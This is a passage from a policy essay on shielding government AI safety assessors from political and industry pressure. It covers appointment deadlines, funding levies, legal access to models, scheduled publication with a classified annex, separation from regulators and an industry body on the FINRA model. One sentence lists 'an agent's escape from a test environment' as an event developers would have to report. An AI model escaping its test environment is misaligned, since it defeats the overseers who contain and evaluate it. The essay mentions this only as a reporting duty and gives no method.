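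Poland's deadline seems to have helped. The act gave parliament two months from its entry into force to appoint the commission's first chair, and the Sejm voted on 18 September, after little more than five weeks, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Sejm* (2026). The commission has since held its first meeting and begun recruiting for the Social Council, according to KRiBSI's website. The deadline applies only to the first chair. When the chair changes later, the outgoing chair stays in office until a successor arrives, a rule that would have prevented the seven weeks of silence at Canada's budget office.

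That rule cannot keep someone who wants to leave, like Fall or Richard Hughes at the OBR. A deadline for naming a successor would have helped more in both cases, since each departure led to months of waiting. The law also needs to specify what happens if ministers miss the deadline. The legislature could then choose from an independent panel's shortlist, so that ministers would lose influence by waiting.

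Congress has fewer options, because the Supreme Court has left it little room to limit the president's power to dismiss executive officials. It could require Senate confirmation of appointees and written reasons for any dismissal. But requiring written reasons is weak protection, because a president may ignore the requirement. The law requires 30 days' notice to Congress before a president dismisses an inspector general, and Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025 without giving it.

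### Paying for the assessor

Hungary's first fiscal council received almost none of the money it had requested while its members were still in their nine-year terms. Protecting an assessor's leaders therefore achieves little if a government can stop paying the staff.

Neither AISI nor the American centre is known to have had its budget cut because of its findings, so stronger budget protection would have prevented little so far. A multi-year settlement could even have harmed the American centre by fixing its budget at $10 million when it needed much more. Such settlements suit a body that already has enough money, as the OBR seems to.

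A separate budget line would help AISI at almost no cost. In 2024 the Tony Blair Institute called on AISI to be more open about its funding and spending, and put the government's allocation at £400 million until the end of the decade. The November 2026 Budget announced a single sum for model testing and other purposes. If AISI's share had its own published line, MPs could see a cut even when the total was growing.

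A levy on AI companies would free the assessor from yearly decisions by ministers or legislators. The Tony Blair Institute saw a strong case for exploring industry contributions to safety testing, and noted that they are normal in many regulated sectors. The danger is that the companies could capture the assessor, and this risk depends heavily on whether payment is compulsory. Suppose five developers share the cost of a $100 million assessor equally. A company that dislikes a report could withdraw its $20 million if payment is voluntary, but not if the law sets the charge.

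A compulsory levy can still distort an assessor's judgement. If each company paid a fixed percentage of its spending on model training, the assessor would lose income whenever developers slowed down, even when its findings supported a slowdown. Lawmakers could avoid this by fixing the assessor's total budget several years ahead and dividing the bill among the companies. The tax authority could collect the money so that the assessor's managers never had to negotiate with the companies they tested.

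Fines that Poland's KRiBSI imposes go to the state budget, so the commission does not gain by punishing companies. The same rule would be sensible for any body that both investigates and fines.

### A legal power over companies

A right of access is weak if the body does not know what to ask for, as the OBR found in March 2024, or if nothing happens to those who refuse, as Kevin Page found in Canada.

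A legal power over companies would have changed less in Britain than its supporters might expect. AISI had already tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, so it did not lack access in that case. A British law would have made it harder for American companies to withhold new models when the White House asked them to in September 2026, but they might have delayed the British launch instead. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), notes that Britain lacks both America's direct influence over the AI industry and the EU's power to shape markets, which is a reason to expect such a delay.

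The power would have been more useful for checking what companies say about themselves, such as OpenAI's estimate of the value of its research agents' work. A good law would cover the records behind such claims as well as the models themselves. It would also require developers to report certain events without being asked, such as the theft of a model or an agent's escape from a test environment.

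A law can require companies to let testers switch off safeguards and to give them enough time, but it can hardly make engineers helpful, so it would be wise to normally rely on voluntary cooperation and use the legal power only when a company refuses. The assessor could also publish a list of the models it received before release, which would have revealed the gap in September without a leak to journalists.

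Refusal must have consequences. Under Poland's act, anyone who obstructs an inspection can face a fine or a court order restricting their liberty.

A strong right of access creates a new risk that a government will misuse it. If the American centre had been able to demand access to any model during the Trump administration's conflict with Anthropic, officials could have used repeated demands to punish the company, and a director who could be dismissed at will might not have resisted. A legislature should therefore protect the assessor's leaders and its right to publish before granting it such access.

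### Publishing on a schedule, with a secret annex

Release dates and methods that were already public helped the US Bureau of Labor Statistics keep publishing unwelcome figures after Trump fired its commissioner.

An AI assessor could follow a similar schedule, with a general report every six months and a shorter one within a set number of days after the release of each major model. Some findings would still be too dangerous to print. The law could deal with them through a classified annex, a secret part of the report that only authorised people may read:

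- The law lists the grounds for withholding a finding, such as instructions that would help an attacker or a company's trade secrets.
- The assessor writes both the public report and the annex. A minister can ask it to move a passage into the annex, but only in writing, on one of the listed grounds and within two weeks.
- Legislators with access to secret material receive the annex on the day the public report appears.
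- A public register shows how many findings the assessor withheld, on which grounds and at whose request.
- The assessor reviews each withheld finding every six months and publishes it once the reason for secrecy has gone, for example because the developer has repaired the flaw.

The two-week limit is meant to stop ministers from delaying a report. The British Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee needs the prime minister's clearance before it publishes. It sent Boris Johnson its report on Russia in October 2019, but he did not clear it before the general election that December, and the committee published it only in July 2020.

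Such a law would have made the reported June 2026 instruction to stop publishing American model reviews much harder to carry out. Officials would have had to object to each report separately and give a reason. The register would have shown the growing number of withheld findings, so Congress would not have needed to write letters asking what had happened. But the president has wide control over what counts as secret, so an administration willing to misuse it could still have moved almost everything into the annex.

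The peers who asked about the Mythos and Fable models would also have learned more. The register could have shown that AISI had found weaknesses, and a later update could have shown whether Anthropic had fixed them. The companies would still have decided when to release the models.

A duty to publish would have made less difference in November 2026, because the prime minister wanted to release the AISI directors' letter and it came out within a day. A law might reasonably exempt private advice like this, as long as it required publication of the test results behind the advice.

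If a register entry shows that the assessor withheld a cyber finding about a particular new model, hackers will know where to look. The register could give only totals at first and name the models after the developers have repaired the flaws. A fixed schedule may also push staff to publish weak results to meet a deadline, so the law should allow a short report that says the tests are unfinished.

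### Which protection works against which pressure

The table rates how much each protection would have helped against what has already happened to the two bodies, and how much it would help against one risk that has not yet clearly caused harm. The ratings are judgements and assume that the government obeys the law.

| Pressure | Founding law | Tenure | Budget | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
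| A minister changes the body's tasks (both bodies, 2025) | Strong | Some | Little | Little | Little |
| The top job changes hands or stays empty (US, 2026) | Little | Strong, with a deadline | Little | Little | Little |
| The body has too little money (US) | Little | Little | Some | Little | Little |
| Officials stop model reviews (US, 2026) | Some | Some | Little | Little | Strong |
| The White House directs the body informally (US, 2026) | Some | Some | Little | Little | Some |
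| A foreign government asks companies to withhold models (UK, 2026) | Little | Little | Little | Some | Some |
| A company releases a model despite a warning (UK, 2026) | Little | Little | Little | Little | Some |
| Staff soften reports to please companies (a risk for both) | Little | Little | Some, unless companies pay voluntarily | Some | Some |

No protection in the table is strong against the foreign government or against a release that goes ahead despite a warning. The first problem needs an agreement between governments. The second needs a regulator, or at least a minister with the power to stop a release.

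### Whether the assessor should also regulate

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes turning AISI into a regulator. The proposal would require licences to train a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations, to run a data centre above a certain computing speed, and to build products on a licensed model. A new board could order a model shut down. ControlAI calls the regulator independent but would place it under what was then the science ministry, which would leave AISI with little protection from ministers despite its great power over companies.

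In GovAI's less prescriptive proposal, Ritchie and colleagues call for a principles-based regulator to oversee the development of the most advanced AI. The law would set out broad duties, such as keeping serious risks under control, and the regulator would decide what they require as the technology changes. This suits AI better than detailed rules that would soon be out of date. But the more discretion a regulator has, the more political its decisions become, and the harder it is to justify shielding it from elected politicians.

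The Tony Blair Institute took the opposite view from ControlAI. After consulting companies, academics and campaigners, it argued in a paper that AISI should become an independent statutory body but never a regulator, because enforcement would lose it the industry's trust. A separate regulator might follow later. Its model was the National Data Guardian, an official who advises the English health service on the use of patients' data. The post is statutory and independent of the health department, but the Information Commissioner enforces the law.

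The main argument for combining assessment and regulation in one body is that AI experts are scarce. Poland's digital ministry feared that several regulators would compete for the same few specialists, and a separate assessor and regulator could compete for them too. A single body can also act on a finding at once, whereas a separate regulator may question the assessor's tests or ignore them.

The better argument for separation is that a regulator that has approved a model has a reason to play down a flaw its own testers find a month after release, because the flaw makes the approval look careless. The United States faced this problem in aviation, where accident investigators once worked within the Transportation Department, which also contained the aviation regulator. Congress moved them out in 1975 so that they could criticise the department freely, though they still have no power to give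 orders to airlines.

Separating the assessor from the regulator therefore seems safer, provided a "comply or explain" rule requires the regulator to respond to the assessor's findings. Experts would still be scarce, but the regulator could use the assessor's tests instead of building its own.

### An industry body on the FINRA model

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a different arrangement on 14 July 2026. He based it on FINRA, a private organisation that polices American brokerage firms, is funded by them and works under the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), AI companies would at first share new models with the body voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Hassabis hoped it would be working before the end of the year. According to Semafor's *DeepMind’s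 Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026), the body could also coordinate a slowdown in development if it found major risks.

The idea quickly attracted interest. Three days after the proposal, the White House was reviewing a similar plan, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Within a week of the proposal, *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) described growing support. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted something stronger. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares his plan to the Federal Aviation Administration because it would create a federal agency with the power, from its first day, to block a model's release.

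An industry body would have avoided several of the American centre's problems. The commerce secretary could not have replaced its director or renamed it, and its budget would not have depended on Congress. It could also have paid salaries closer to those at AI companies.

A voluntary AI assessment body would be much more exposed to pressure from its members than FINRA is. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, so no single firm can do it much harm by objecting. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, and losing even one would seriously weaken a body that depended on them. American law also requires nearly every brokerage to join FINRA, whereas AI companies could leave a voluntary body until Congress made membership mandatory. Members that dislike bad publicity might also prefer a body that publishes little.

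Federal oversight would not fully solve this. In 2024 an appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body needs government supervision to use such power. An AI body that could block releases would probably need a similar supervisor. Since the Supreme Court's ruling on the Federal Trade Commission, the president can probably dismiss that supervisor's leaders at will. Companies would then pay the assessor, and the White House could influence its most important decisions.

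Hassabis's plan is a poor substitute for a public assessor, but it could still provide money and technical help. Companies could fund a common set of tests, and a public assessor could run some of them itself and publish the results.

### Answering to the legislature

An assessor could instead belong to the legislature, as Britain's audit office and Canada's budget officer do. Ministers could not dismiss its head or hold back its reports. In the United States, this would also avoid most constitutional disputes over dismissals, as long as the assessor only tested and advised.

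Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise members on scientific questions. In 1995 a new Republican majority that wanted to cut spending stopped funding the office, which cost about $20 million a year, and it closed, although Congress never repealed the act that created it. Legislators can therefore close an assessor by cutting its funding as easily as ministers can, particularly if they see it as the other party's project.

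An office of Parliament or Congress would also find it harder to get intelligence from government agencies, and companies might fear that politicians would leak their secrets. A mixed arrangement looks more practical for Britain. AISI could stay in the executive, where it can work with the cyber security agencies. A committee of MPs could approve its leaders, review its budget and receive the classified annex.

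### The case against formal independence

Formal independence could leave an assessor free to speak but with less worth saying.

An assessment body outside government would probably lose influence before anything else. Governments sometimes have to decide about a new model within days. An adviser near the prime minister can explain a test result the same afternoon, whereas an outside body may have to publish a report and hope that ministers read it.

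The assessor would also risk losing access to secrets. Knowing what attackers are already trying would help it judge whether a model makes a cyberattack more likely. Intelligence agencies know most about that, but they may hesitate to tell a body with a legal duty to publish. Ministers may also stop discussing their plans with its leaders. A law that protects the assessor's public reports could therefore make its private advice worse. If it can offer staff less influence and less access to secrets, it might also lose more of them to AI companies.

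These drawbacks are serious, but independence does not always cause them. The OBR is outside the Treasury but still sees the Budget measures in confidence, because the chancellor has promised to use its forecast and needs it on time. No minister needs AISI's assessment in the same way. Parliament could create that need by requiring an assessment before government departments adopt a new advanced model. Ministers would then have a practical reason to keep the institute informed, and the rule would need no new powers over private companies.

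Staying inside government does not guarantee influence either. The American centre sits in the Commerce Department, yet it was only marginally involved when the department blocked Anthropic's models. Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, set up by ministers in 2018, was supposed to become independent but never did. The Tony Blair Institute judged that this had made it less effective and warned the government not to repeat the mistake with AISI.

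The objections apply most strongly to moving an assessor out of government altogether, and less to giving its leaders fixed terms and letting them publish test results while the staff stay in government. Such an assessor could still give confidential advice, as long as it followed the publication rules for its test results. But its leader would need firm control over hiring and over what the staff work on. Poland's negotiators took that control away from KRiBSI's chair before the commission had begun.
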